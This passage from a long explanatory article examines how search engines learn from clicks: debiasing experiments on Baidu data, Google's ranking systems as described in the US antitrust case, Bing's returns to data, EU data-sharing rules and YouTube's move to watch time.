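| Whole list | Inverse propensity weighting | – | 7.89 |
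| Whole list | Dual learning algorithm | – | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | None | – | 8.23 |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | – | 8.22 |

The corrections made the systems better at predicting clicks but didn't reliably improve the rankings as judged by experts. Inverse propensity weighting even lowered the expert score when the system evaluated each result separately. Changing the training objective made a much bigger difference than correcting for position.

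Every click-trained system scored lower than BM25, a standard formula that rates pages by how well their words match the query. BM25 scored 9.54 without learning from clicks. Some of the systems had BM25's rating of each page as an input and still produced worse rankings than the formula alone.

The corrections had larger effects, both positive and negative, when the researchers used them to train the language model itself. The two-tower model raised the expert score from 7.25 to 7.46. Inverse propensity weighting with the whole-list objective lowered it from 8.48 to 7.45.

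All four estimates found plenty of position bias, so a lack of it doesn't explain the result. Hager and colleagues considered several other explanations. One is that the training and test data were too different. The systems learned from clicks on the top ten results, while the experts also graded much lower-ranked pages from the top 1,000, and only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranking was also strong, which left less room for improvement.

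Experts may also sometimes fail to guess what users want, a possibility that Dou and colleagues raised. If so, a system that predicts clicks better might serve users better even though its expert score doesn't rise. The Baidu data can't settle this, because it doesn't directly measure whether people found what they needed. The results come from a single search engine and don't refute the mathematics, but they suggest that position bias wasn't the main reason clicks and expert grades differed on Baidu.

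### Newer results on Baidu clicks

*RewardRank* (2025) reports a modest gain on the same data. Its method reached an expert score of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for the uncorrected LambdaRank system, although it wasn't designed to maximise that score. Both scores are well below the 9.54 that Hager and colleagues measured for BM25.

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked whether clicks are still the best cheap source of labels in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* They had a language model judge the relevance of about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages, then compared systems trained on these labels with systems trained on clicks, using one public dataset and one from Baidu. Grading whole lists of results took 7.6 hours on eight graphics processors, or about $50 at the price the paper gives.

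Clicks worked better for common queries, and the language model's labels worked better for the rest. For a common query, the engine has usually found many pages on the right topic, and clicks help show which ones people prefer. The click-trained systems also made better use of signs of a page's quality and authority. Rare queries get too few clicks to show what people prefer, but a language model can label a page that nobody has clicked.

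The systems trained on the language model's labels were also better at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Click logs contain few irrelevant pages, because search engines rarely put them in the top ten. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant pages to the training data, the click-trained systems improved. This supports the idea that the Baidu systems did poorly partly because the experts' test included kinds of pages missing from the click logs. A system that used both clicks and the language model's labels, and adjusted the balance between them according to how common the query was, did better on both common and rare queries.

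### When no correction can work

Before Hager and colleagues published their results, Oosterhuis (2022) had shown in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* that corrections of this kind have a mathematical limit. Researchers usually assume a model of how people click and then find a correction for it. Oosterhuis instead started from a general description of the corrections and asked what kinds of clicking they could handle.

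Nearly all of them convert each showing of a result into a number and then average the numbers. For a result shown in a particular way, there are only two possible numbers: *a* if the user clicks and *b* if not. Inverse propensity weighting uses *a* = 1/*p* and *b* = 0. If the chance of a click is P, the average will be

P × *a* + (1 − P) × *b* = *b* + P × (*a* − *b*)

This is a straight line in P. For the average to equal the result's relevance R, whatever that relevance is, P must also be a straight line in R:

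P = αR + β

where α and β may depend on how the engine shows the result, but not on how relevant it is. If the engine varies the display, the condition applies to the average over those displays. When clicks don't follow this pattern, no choice of *a* and *b* removes the bias, and neither does more data.

Some realistic behaviour fits the pattern. If users click some top results out of trust, regardless of relevance, those clicks go into β, which the operator can subtract before dividing by α. The pattern also covers people who read down the list and click the first result they like, with α as the chance that they haven't clicked anything earlier.

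But suppose users look at the whole list and click one result, with a probability equal to its share of the list's total relevance. If the other results have a combined relevance of 0.01, a result with relevance 0.1 gets the click 91% of the time (0.1/0.11), and a result with relevance 1 gets it 99% of the time (1/1.01). A tenfold difference in relevance changes the click rate by only 8 percentage points. The relationship between relevance and click rate is curved, so no correction of this type can be unbiased. Oosterhuis leaves open whether methods that don't convert and average individual clicks could work, but expects that to be much harder to prove.

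An alternative is to fit a model of clicking to the data and estimate position effects and relevance together. This approach doesn't have the same limit, but the data may not contain enough information to find the right answer. Oosterhuis gives an example with four results in two different orders:

| Position | First order | Click rate | Second order | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | B | 0.80 |
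| 2 | B | 0.64 | A | 0.72 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.20 |
| 4 | D | 0.05 | C | 0.10 |

If users always examine the first position, A's relevance must be 0.9 and B's must be 0.8. C is twice as relevant as D, but C and D never appeared in the top two positions, so these clicks don't determine how they compare with A and B. If users always examine the third position, C's relevance is 0.4, and C is worse than both A and B. If they examine it 40% of the time, C's relevance is 1.0, and C is the best result. More clicks on the same two orders wouldn't settle which case is true, but showing C or D in one of the top two positions would.

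Hager and colleagues thought this problem was unlikely to explain the results on Baidu, because their four estimates of position bias were similar. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four estimates assumed the same basic model of clicking, and three of them relied on cases where the same page had appeared at different positions for the same query. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that Baidu probably hadn't moved those pages at random. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) agrees with Oosterhuis that fitting a model of clicking does not by itself guarantee an unbiased estimate.

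Oosterhuis also found a flaw in pairwise debiasing, one of the methods in the Baidu comparison. The method assumes that, at each position, the click rate is a fixed multiple of relevance and the rate of not clicking is a fixed multiple of irrelevance. The two rates must add up to one for every result. If results at that position differ in relevance, this is possible only when both multiples equal one, so the method's assumptions hold only when there is no position bias to correct. On Baidu, it did no better than the uncorrected system and sometimes worse.

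An imperfect correction can still be useful, however. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the correction improved rankings even when the examination chances were wrong, as long as they were overestimated for rarely examined positions. Underestimating them gave too much weight to a few clicks and could do harm. Oosterhuis accepts that these methods have improved real search and recommendation systems, but he objects to treating unbiasedness as a requirement, especially since researchers often prove that a method is unbiased and then use clipping in their experiments. He recommends replacing the name "unbiased learning to rank" with "debiased" or "click-based" learning to rank.

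## Google: ranking from queries and clicks

Experts judged that systems trained on clicks from Baidu ranked pages worse than a simple word-matching formula. Google nevertheless relies on clicks and queries throughout its search engine. Outsiders knew little about how it does this until the US government sued the company for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. Google's engineers explained their ranking systems under oath, and in August 2024 the court ruled against the company. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out the remedies, which include sharing some of its click and query data with rivals. Both rulings rest on testimony and internal documents, not experiments, and many of the witnesses worked for companies with a stake in the outcome.

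### From crawling to ranking

The court found that Google "incorporates user data into every step of the search process". The process starts with crawling, in which software visits web pages and copies them. No search engine can revisit the whole web constantly, so Google uses data from its users to decide which sites to crawl, in what order and how often. If many people suddenly search for an election result, for instance, Google needs recent copies of news sites.

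Google keeps copies of web pages in an index and searches it when someone types a query. User data helps its engineers make sure the index covers the subjects people ask about. Repeated searches for a missing page are evidence of a gap, which clicks alone can't reveal because nobody can click on a page that isn't in the index.

Google then works out what the query means. Someone who types "football" in Britain probably wants different results from someone who types it in the United States. The best results for "us open" are about golf in June and tennis in September. People searching on phones more often want something nearby, so Google also takes the type of device into account.

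Clicks matter most in the last step, ranking. An internal Google document describes each search as producing "crystal-clear user feedback" about which result is better. The Cornell and Baidu studies suggest this is exaggerated. But the same document says that learning from this feedback was perhaps the main way Google's ranking had improved in 15 years.

Some parts of the results page depend little on user behaviour. Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, draws on websites, data suppliers and local businesses. A Google executive testified that clicks and queries don't play a "particularly meaningful" role in building it.

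### Learning from retyped queries

The query chains that the Cornell researchers used to improve rankings can also reveal spelling mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people search for "accomodation york", and 300 of them then type "accommodation york" and click a result. Of 20,000 people who start with the correct spelling, only 10 switch to the wrong one. Because 30% switch in one direction and 0.05% in the other, the engine can safely treat "accomodation" as the mistake. The method doesn't need a dictionary, so it also works for new words and people's names.

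A correction that suits one group of users may be wrong for another. On a general search engine, most people who type "lexus" want the car, not the database that Cornell's library users wanted.

Synonyms leave a different pattern in the log. Some people who search for "cheap flights" try "low-cost flights" next, others do the reverse, and both groups end up on the same pages. The engine can then show pages about "low-cost flights" to someone who searched for "cheap flights". But it also has to learn when the words are interchangeable, because "cheap" doesn't mean "low-cost" in a search for the band Cheap Trick.

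Search engines can also use retyped queries to make suggestions. If many people follow "us open" with "us open scores", the engine can offer the longer query before others type it. This creates a small feedback loop, since some people will choose a suggestion only because it is on the screen, and the engine will count their choices as further evidence that it is popular.

The data behind Google's Glue system, which the court describes as a "super query log", includes spelling corrections and suggestions as well as clicks. According to one Google document, the reasoning behind learning language this way is that "words are defined by the responses that they elicit from people".

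### Systems that memorise

Navboost, one of Google's main ranking systems, is essentially a giant table of queries, results and clicks. When someone types a query, Google can look up what earlier users clicked after typing the same thing. The court calls Navboost a "memorization system". A Microsoft witness similarly said that a search engine can memorise which results are good after people have issued a query, clicked on certain results and read them.

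Glue extends the table to everything else on the results page, such as images, maps and boxes of facts. Its data includes the query's language, the user's location and device, what Google showed, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long the user stayed on the results page. These records contain much of what engineers would need to correct for the effect of a result's position on clicks, but the opinion doesn't say what corrections Google makes.

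Query-based Salient Terms (QBST) learns which words and pairs of words should appear prominently on pages relevant to a query, according to the court's 2024 ruling. A good page for "who wrote hamlet", for example, should contain "Shakespeare", even though the user didn't type it.

Memorising works well for facts that a page's text doesn't reveal, such as what most people mean by "oed". Google trains Navboost on 13 months of clicks and queries from users worldwide, which is long enough to include every annual event at least once. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

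A table has no entry for a query nobody has typed before. According to an internal Google document, long-tail queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries. The average query outside the long tail therefore occurs about 18 times as often as the average query in it, so the table holds very little evidence about most distinct queries.

Old entries can also mislead. A Microsoft witness gave the example of people asking why the White House flags were at half-staff on a particular day. Ranking results by last year's clicks would lead them to an explanation of the wrong event.

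### Systems that generalise

To answer unfamiliar queries, Google also uses systems that learn general patterns. One is RankEmbed, whose later version is called RankEmbedBERT. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A common way to compare a query *q* with a document *d* is to multiply the matching numbers in their lists and add up the results:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *qₙdₙ*

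Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. The first could measure how medical a text is and the second how political. The query "heart attack signs" might be (0.9, 0.1), and a page on the symptoms of myocardial infarction might be (0.8, 0.2). Their similarity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A page about attack ads in an election, at (0.1, 0.9), scores only 0.18. The medical page ranks higher although it shares no important word with the query, and the method works even if the engine has never received that query before.

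Training determines the numbers. Each example of a query and a page that people found useful moves the two closer together. This also affects other queries and pages with similar meanings, so a click on one result can improve the ranking for new queries.

The two approaches need very different amounts of data:

| | Navboost | RankEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Stores what people clicked for each query | Compares the meaning of queries and pages |
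| Training data | 13 months of clicks and queries | Part of 70 days of search logs, plus scores from human raters |
| Query it has never seen | No record to use | Can still estimate which pages are relevant |

RankEmbed uses one hundredth of the data that Google needed to train earlier ranking models but gives better results, according to testimony that the court accepted. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, said that RankEmbedBERT particularly helped with long-tail queries.

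The newer model also has a better design, so the comparison doesn't show that clicks have become much less important, or what either system would lose with fewer of them. RankEmbed still learns from the behaviour of Google's users, and engineers have to retrain it to keep up with new events. Google also kept its memorising systems and still pays to store their data.

The human ratings may matter as well, since raters can also score the irrelevant pages that are scarce in click logs.

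### Can language models replace clicks?

A large language model is trained on much of the web, so it may be able to judge whether a page answers a question without any evidence from users. Neeva, a small search engine founded by the former Google executive Sridhar Ramaswamy, tried using such models to make up for its shortage of clicks. Ramaswamy testified that they helped, but that finding the most relevant pages for a query still benefited enormously from click data. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, but that is weak evidence about the technology, because a search engine also needs users and money. In 2024, the court concluded that AI had not replaced the traditional ingredients of search.

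By 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would previously have searched for. The court's second opinion found that language models still had trouble with recent events and lesser-known facts. A model's training data doesn't cover events after it was collected, and a model asked about them may produce a plausible but made-up answer. The usual remedy is grounding, in which the chatbot sends a query to a search engine and bases its answer on the results.

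Google doesn't use clicks to pre-train the base versions of Gemini, its language model, because it decided that the benefit didn't justify it. But clicks do affect which pages Gemini receives before it answers, because Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, a system that ranks pages using RankEmbed's signals. FastSearch retrieves fewer pages than ordinary search, which makes it faster but lowers the quality of its results.

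It is unclear how much this improves the answers. OpenAI's Nick Turley estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries, where good search results should matter most. But the plaintiffs didn't show that Google's extra data made its AI answers better than its competitors', and the court found that Gemini had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy. This suggests that having the most clicks doesn't guarantee having the best chatbot, though the chatbots also differed in many other ways.

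Yu and colleagues' test is more direct because they trained the same kind of ranking system on clicks and on a language model's labels. The table shows their results on Baidu searches. The score compares the order of the top ten results with the best possible order, which would score 1.

| How common the query is | Trained on clicks | Trained on the language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.627 | 0.620 |
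| Middle | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |
| All | 0.606 | 0.631 |

Clicks did only slightly better than the labels on common queries, while the labels led by a much wider margin on rare ones. In a second test, on data from the Chinese search engine Sogou, clicks were much better at choosing the first result for common queries, scoring 0.92 against 0.83. The difference almost disappeared over the top ten results.

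The test probably favours the language model, because the model labelled pages using the same guidelines as the human judges who graded the final rankings. But Yu and colleagues used only one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and a stronger one might produce better labels.

Yu and colleagues also gave the model PageRank scores, which measure a site's importance from the links pointing to it, so that it could better judge a site's authority, but this didn't help. They conclude that language models can't yet fully replace clicks, though their results suggest that a search engine with few users could now make up much of the difference on rare queries.

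### Searches that end without a click

All the methods above have trouble with searches that end without a click, because such searches may have succeeded or failed. The position correction counts every result as zero, and the Cornell rule Click > Skip Above can't be applied without a click.

Search companies at first treated searches that ended without a click as failures. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search whose results page met the user's need without a click or a new query. They examined abandoned searches on phones and computers in three countries or regions. A significant share were potentially good, and the share was higher on phones in all three.

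Telling good abandonment from bad is difficult, even using the rest of the search session. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) added data on how people touched and scrolled the screen. Their model identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy, significantly better than one that used only queries and search sessions. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) links the problem to search engines' move towards showing answers directly, which has gone much further since.

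### What AI summaries do to clicks

In Pew's browsing data from March 2025, people clicked ordinary results about half as often when Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data further and found that the difference remained after accounting for the wording and length of queries and each person's habits. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits.

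This data has weaknesses. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. They also counted a browsing session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, so some "ended" sessions may have been short pauses. And without random assignment, they couldn't show that the summaries caused the difference.

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group of 374, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

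Together, the two groups made 70,132 searches. The extension recorded when a summary would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups:

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when the summary's place was at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
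| Clicks per search when its place was further down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The groups behaved almost identically in searches that didn't trigger a summary, so the summaries caused the loss of clicks. They appeared in about 42% of searches and, by these figures, reduced clicks to outside websites by about 16% overall.

The loss is also uneven, which matters for a system that learns from clicks. When a summary was at the top, the first result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the summary. Its click rate fell by about half even though the page was just as relevant. Google knows when it showed a summary and can adjust for this, much as it can for position, but it can't recover what the missing clicks would have shown about which pages people preferred.

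In a later account with slightly larger effects, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked stayed on the website for about as long, and left it immediately about as often, whether or not Google showed summaries. This gives no sign that summaries removed only casual visits and left clicks from more interested readers, which might be more informative.

Most of the evidence on whether the extra searches without a click succeeded is indirect. At the end of the experiment, people whose summaries had been hidden rated their search experience about the same as everyone else. Hiding the summaries should have raised the ratings if they had often left people without an answer, and lowered them if they had saved people a lot of trouble. But participants rated two weeks of searching as a whole, so the survey could easily have missed small effects or a mixture of good and bad ones.

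The extension sent all searches from a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page. This group reacted more strongly, and many of them removed the extension or installed other software to get around it. People who did this were clearly dissatisfied, even if the log contained no failed clicks.

Google has its own evidence that people like the summaries. An executive acknowledged that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2% since the summaries were introduced, and the court thought the summaries might have strengthened Google's position. But Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched. Even a real increase could have more than one explanation, since people also searched more when a bug made Bing's results worse.

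As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website, according to a SparkToro analysis cited by the UCLA Anderson Review. Some of these searchers will have read a wrong answer and believed it. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy, in which AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A parent who trusts a mistaken summary may leave as satisfied as one who reads a correct one, and the log will look the same in both cases.

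## Bing: how much more click data helps

If clicks and queries are as useful as Google's documents suggest, the search engine with the most users should have the best results, which should attract still more users. The US court accepted this argument in 2024, finding that Google's scale improves its quality. It noted that Bing would need 17 years to match 13 months of Google's data, and that in a comparison of the phrases people typed into the two engines, 93% of the unique phrases were typed only into Google.

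These figures show how much more data Google has, but not how much that data improves its results. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's own logs to estimate this. They predicted that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result, from 23.5% to 24.8%. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research and another has consulted for Google in litigation, so their ties are not all to one company.

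### Following new queries

The researchers sampled 43,991 queries that had been absent from Bing's records for a year, then tracked every search for them from January 2022 to January 2023. Bing starts with almost no data on such a query, so if more data helps, its results should improve as searches accumulate.

Comparing each query with its own past avoids a bias in the easier method, which is to compare popular queries with rare ones. Some very common queries, such as "facebook.com", are also very easy to answer, so popular queries would seem to benefit from data even if it made no difference.

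People who type the same query at different times may want different things. On the day of a news event, many want to read about it. A week later, some only want to check the date, which they can do without clicking. The click-through rate can therefore fall while the results get better. In Bing's logs, the rate drifted downwards over time, but it jumped when Bing put a different page on top.

Allcott and colleagues therefore used only the differences that came from changing the top result. Suppose Bing shows page A on top for the first 40 searches and page B after that, and people click A 20% of the time and B 26% of the time. The researchers would assign 20% to every search with A on top and 26% to every search with B on top. This removes any drift while the same page stays on top and leaves only the 6-point gain from switching to B.

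The method assumes that extra data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. If Bing also used the data to change how the page looked for particular queries, the method would miss that effect or confuse it with something else. The researchers think such changes are unlikely, but they call their assumptions strong and this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

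### What a doubling is worth

They fitted the following curve, in which *n* is the number of earlier searches for a query:

click-through rate = α + β × (*n*^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here α is the starting rate, β sets the size of the gains, and θ sets how quickly they shrink. If θ is 0, the thousandth search adds as much as the second. As θ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, α + β ln *n*, and every doubling of the data adds the same amount. The estimate of θ was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, so the return to data is close to logarithmic.

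Between 1 and 5,000 searches, each doubling adds about half a percentage point on average. The table shows what the fitted curve gives for each tenfold increase:

| Searches so far | Extra searches needed | Gain in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.4 points |
| From 10 to 100 | 90 | 1.6 points |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 1.8 points |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.0 points |

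More click data keeps producing gains, but each gain takes about ten times as many searches as the one before. This supports Google's argument that the returns to data diminish quickly. It also supports Google's critics, because a rival with a fraction of Google's data stays behind however much both collect.

The predicted rise to 24.8% is an average over all Bing searches, not just new queries, and means 13,000 more clicks on the top result per million searches. According to the fitted curve, a rise of that size takes roughly four times Bing's data. The court's comparison of 17 years with 13 months implies a larger gap, about 16 times, perhaps because Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop search, where Bing is relatively strong. But putting 16 into the same formula gives only about 26%, because the return to data is logarithmic and even a large error in the size of Google's lead changes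 the prediction little.

A much smaller engine would have more to gain. If its results improved along the same curve, an engine with a hundredth of Bing's data could gain about 5 points by matching Google's. In practice, many small engines show results bought from Google or Bing, so they don't rely only on their own click data.

Earlier studies found gains of similar size. According to Allcott and colleagues, He and colleagues (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a rise of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve. So unusually small returns don't seem to explain Allcott and colleagues' modest conclusion.

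### What the click-through rate misses

The click-through rate is a proxy for search quality, so it's hard to tell from a 1.3-point rise how much better search would become. The experiments that rearranged Google's results showed that people click the top result partly because it is on top. Some would have clicked a worse page in the same place, so replacing it with a better one may help more people than the number of extra clicks.

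Clicks can also move in the opposite direction from quality, because a misleading summary of a page can attract clicks and a good one can make a click unnecessary. The logs also predate AI summaries, which reduce clicks, so repeating the study today might produce a different curve even if more data improved the results just as much.

The estimate for popular queries is an extrapolation too, because new queries rarely become very popular within a year. The main version also assumes that Bing learns about a query only from searches for that same query. Modern ranking systems also learn from similar queries, but Allcott and colleagues got much the same results when they allowed for this.

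### Whether better results bring more users

The court's argument also depends on people switching to a search engine when its results improve. Allcott and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 2,354 desktop users, almost all of whom mainly used Google. They offered some participants $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results.

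People who saw Bing's results in reverse order rated its relevance and overall quality lower. Yet Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who saw the normal order, with a standard error of 2.9. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. Bing's engineers treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction. This result suggests that the sign can be weak, because people may notice that results are worse and keep using the search engine anyway.

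Lack of experience with Bing seems to have mattered more. A third of the Google users who were paid to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it when the payments ended. Two thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

In a simulation that combined these findings, sharing Google's data left Google's share of US desktop search at 88.9% and benefited the average consumer by one cent a year. Correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the other obstacles to switching raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. The simulation covers only Google and Bing, so it leaves out chatbots and new search engines that might use the data differently. It also concerns market share more than quality, and better results can help Bing's existing users even if nobody switches.

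Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, cite a more favourable view of sharing. They say Klein and colleagues (2022) showed that competing products can improve only if large search engines share user data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the simulation, since a rival's results can improve without its market share changing much.

### Borrowed search suggestions

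Lei and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on what a smaller search product gains from a larger one. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. About 100 million people used this feature each month. The company collected candidate suggestions from its own data and from a leading search engine, and its algorithm chose which ones to show.

The researchers randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups for 108 days. One group continued to get suggestions from both sources, while for the other the algorithm could choose only from the company's own candidates. The algorithm and the app's design stayed the same, so any difference between the groups came from losing the borrowed suggestions.

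Without the borrowed suggestions, people clicked suggestions 4.6% less often. Lei and colleagues estimated that a 10% change in the click rate on suggestions changes the click rate on the top search result by 1.85%. By that estimate, the loss reduced clicks on the top result by just under 1%. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

The loss was about 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last three or four. A short test would have overstated the long-term value of the borrowed suggestions by a factor of two. The loss probably shrank because the company learned from its users' searches once its own suggestions no longer competed with borrowed ones. The loss was smaller for queries on which the company had accumulated more data of its own. Lei and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but they found that several other explanations, such as users getting used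 to the change, didn't account for the pattern.

Borrowing has a real drawback that the Bing study couldn't detect. A company that shows someone else's suggestions collects fewer clicks on its own suggestions, so it learns less about how to improve them. But the experiment concerned finished suggestions, not raw clicks and queries. A rival that gets raw data still has to build its own ranking system, so sharing raw data may do less to discourage learning.

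Heavy users lost more than light users when the company removed the borrowed suggestions, though one might have expected outside data to help most with people the company knew little about.

### Why rare queries matter

On Bing, 38.7% of searches over 12 months were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times. This is close to Google's estimate for the long tail.

Data that leaves out the long tail can therefore look much more complete than it is. Imagine 1,000 searches, of which 650 are for ten popular queries and the other 350 are each for a different query that only one person typed. Deleting the rare queries removes only 35% of the searches but 97% of the distinct queries.

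The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has required Google to offer rival search engines anonymised search data since March 2024. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that examined the EU's later decision, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Google gave figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in a quarter.

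These thresholds removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and 30% to 40% of query volume, according to PPC Land. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired only a small sample. The data was also four and a half months old on average when it arrived, and a full quarterly file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

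Whether the missing third of searches contained most of the value depends on how quickly returns diminish for popular queries. If the logarithmic curve held for every query, multiplying the data by 16 would improve common and rare queries by about the same number of points, and a dataset without rare queries would lose roughly a third of the benefit. If returns on popular queries level off sooner, which seems plausible, the case that rare queries hold most of the value is much stronger. Bing has already seen millions of searches for "facebook.com", so more data would barely improve those results. Allcott and colleagues can't test this properly with new queries. But if Google is right that returns diminish quickly, most of the remaining benefit should be in the rare queries that its thresholds removed.

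Language models complicate the question of how much more click data helps, since their labels worked better than clicks for rare queries in Yu and colleagues' test on Baidu. But those queries had few clicks, and sharing data would provide more. It is unclear whether the labels would still work better than clicks if the clicks came from Google.

### Rare queries and privacy

Rare queries are also the hardest to share safely. People search for their own names, addresses and illnesses, and an unusual query can identify the person who typed it. Google's 30-user rule protects people from this, but it also removes harmless queries that few people phrase exactly the same way.

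On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to check the parts of a query instead of requiring many people to have typed the whole query. A search for "quiet pushchair for cobbled streets" can pass this check even if few people have typed it, because its words are common. Google must remove queries that contain a rare term, such as someone's full name or bank account number. It must also remove unusually long queries, and make the user's location and other details vague enough that at least 1,000 users share them.

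Google argued that this kind of sharing was unsafe. In April, it said its security team had needed less than two hours to link individual queries to named users under the proposed rules. The Commission revised the rules before adopting them, and it relies on contracts and yearly audits to limit the remaining risk. Google had also suggested using a language model to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. This would hide unusual wording but lose some of what makes the query informative. The Commission concluded that its own method kept more of the data's value.

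The new data will contain much of what researchers need to interpret clicks, including each result's position, what the user clicked and roughly how long they stayed. It will also include groups of up to three consecutive queries, which is enough to show many of the corrections that the Cornell researchers learned from.

Google must remove the addresses of ads but still record when someone clicked one. PPC Land cites the decision's example of a search for "odm", which can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. In the example, 70% of users click a hockey ad, 10% click an ordinary hockey link and 20% click an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival that sees only the ordinary links would conclude that most people want manufacturers. If it also knows that most clicks went to an ad, it can at least recognize that this conclusion may be wrong.

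### What Google must share

The US court has ordered sharing too, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The two orders differ mainly in how much user data they cover and how often Google must provide it:

| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Data behind Google's Glue and RankEmbed systems | Anonymised queries, results shown, their positions and users' actions |
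| Other data | A list of the pages in Google's index, with crawl dates and spam scores | None |
| Frequency | At least twice | Daily batches, for up to five years per company |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a reasonable return |
| AI chatbots | Count as competitors if answering questions on many topics is a main function | Qualify if they offer web search |

Neither order makes Google share its algorithms. Companies must also meet other conditions, such as having at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. The EU decision allows a chatbot company to use the data to improve its search for web pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model.

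Both orders are meant to prevent the dependence that Lei and colleagues found. The US judgment also requires Google to supply finished search results to competitors for five years, but competitors can use them for at most 40% of their US queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that. In the EU, competitors will receive the data at least seven days late, partly to encourage them to develop their own technology.

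Google appealed the US order in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing (Berg, 2026, *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*). The US government has also appealed because it wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

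The EU decision is already binding, though Google can challenge it in court. Google must start sharing the new data by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

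## YouTube: from clicks to watch time and surveys

YouTube, Google's video site, had plenty of data, unlike Bing. In 2012, its users watched more than 4 billion hours of video a month. But it counted the wrong thing, and it has changed or added to its main signal several times since. Most of the evidence about these changes comes from YouTube itself, which describes its methods more readily than it publishes results.

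### Why clicks rewarded misleading titles

Viewers decide whether to click a video based on its title and thumbnail, before they have seen any of it. A creator can therefore get more clicks by changing the title and thumbnail without improving the video. If the site ranks videos by clicks, it sends that creator more viewers, and other creators learn to do the same. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube acknowledged that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example.

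Misleading titles also inflate the number of clicks. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, which YouTube published in 2021, describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks a video that seems to show the match, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. The next several videos are similar. If the fan finds the footage on the fifth try, the log contains five views, where accurate titles would have produced one. Bing's engineers had the same problem when failed searches raised the number of queries per user.

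### The switch to watch time

In March 2012, YouTube began choosing its suggested videos by how much they added to the time people spent watching. It made a similar change to search that October. YouTube wanted to lengthen the whole viewing session, so it also gave a video credit for what people watched after it.

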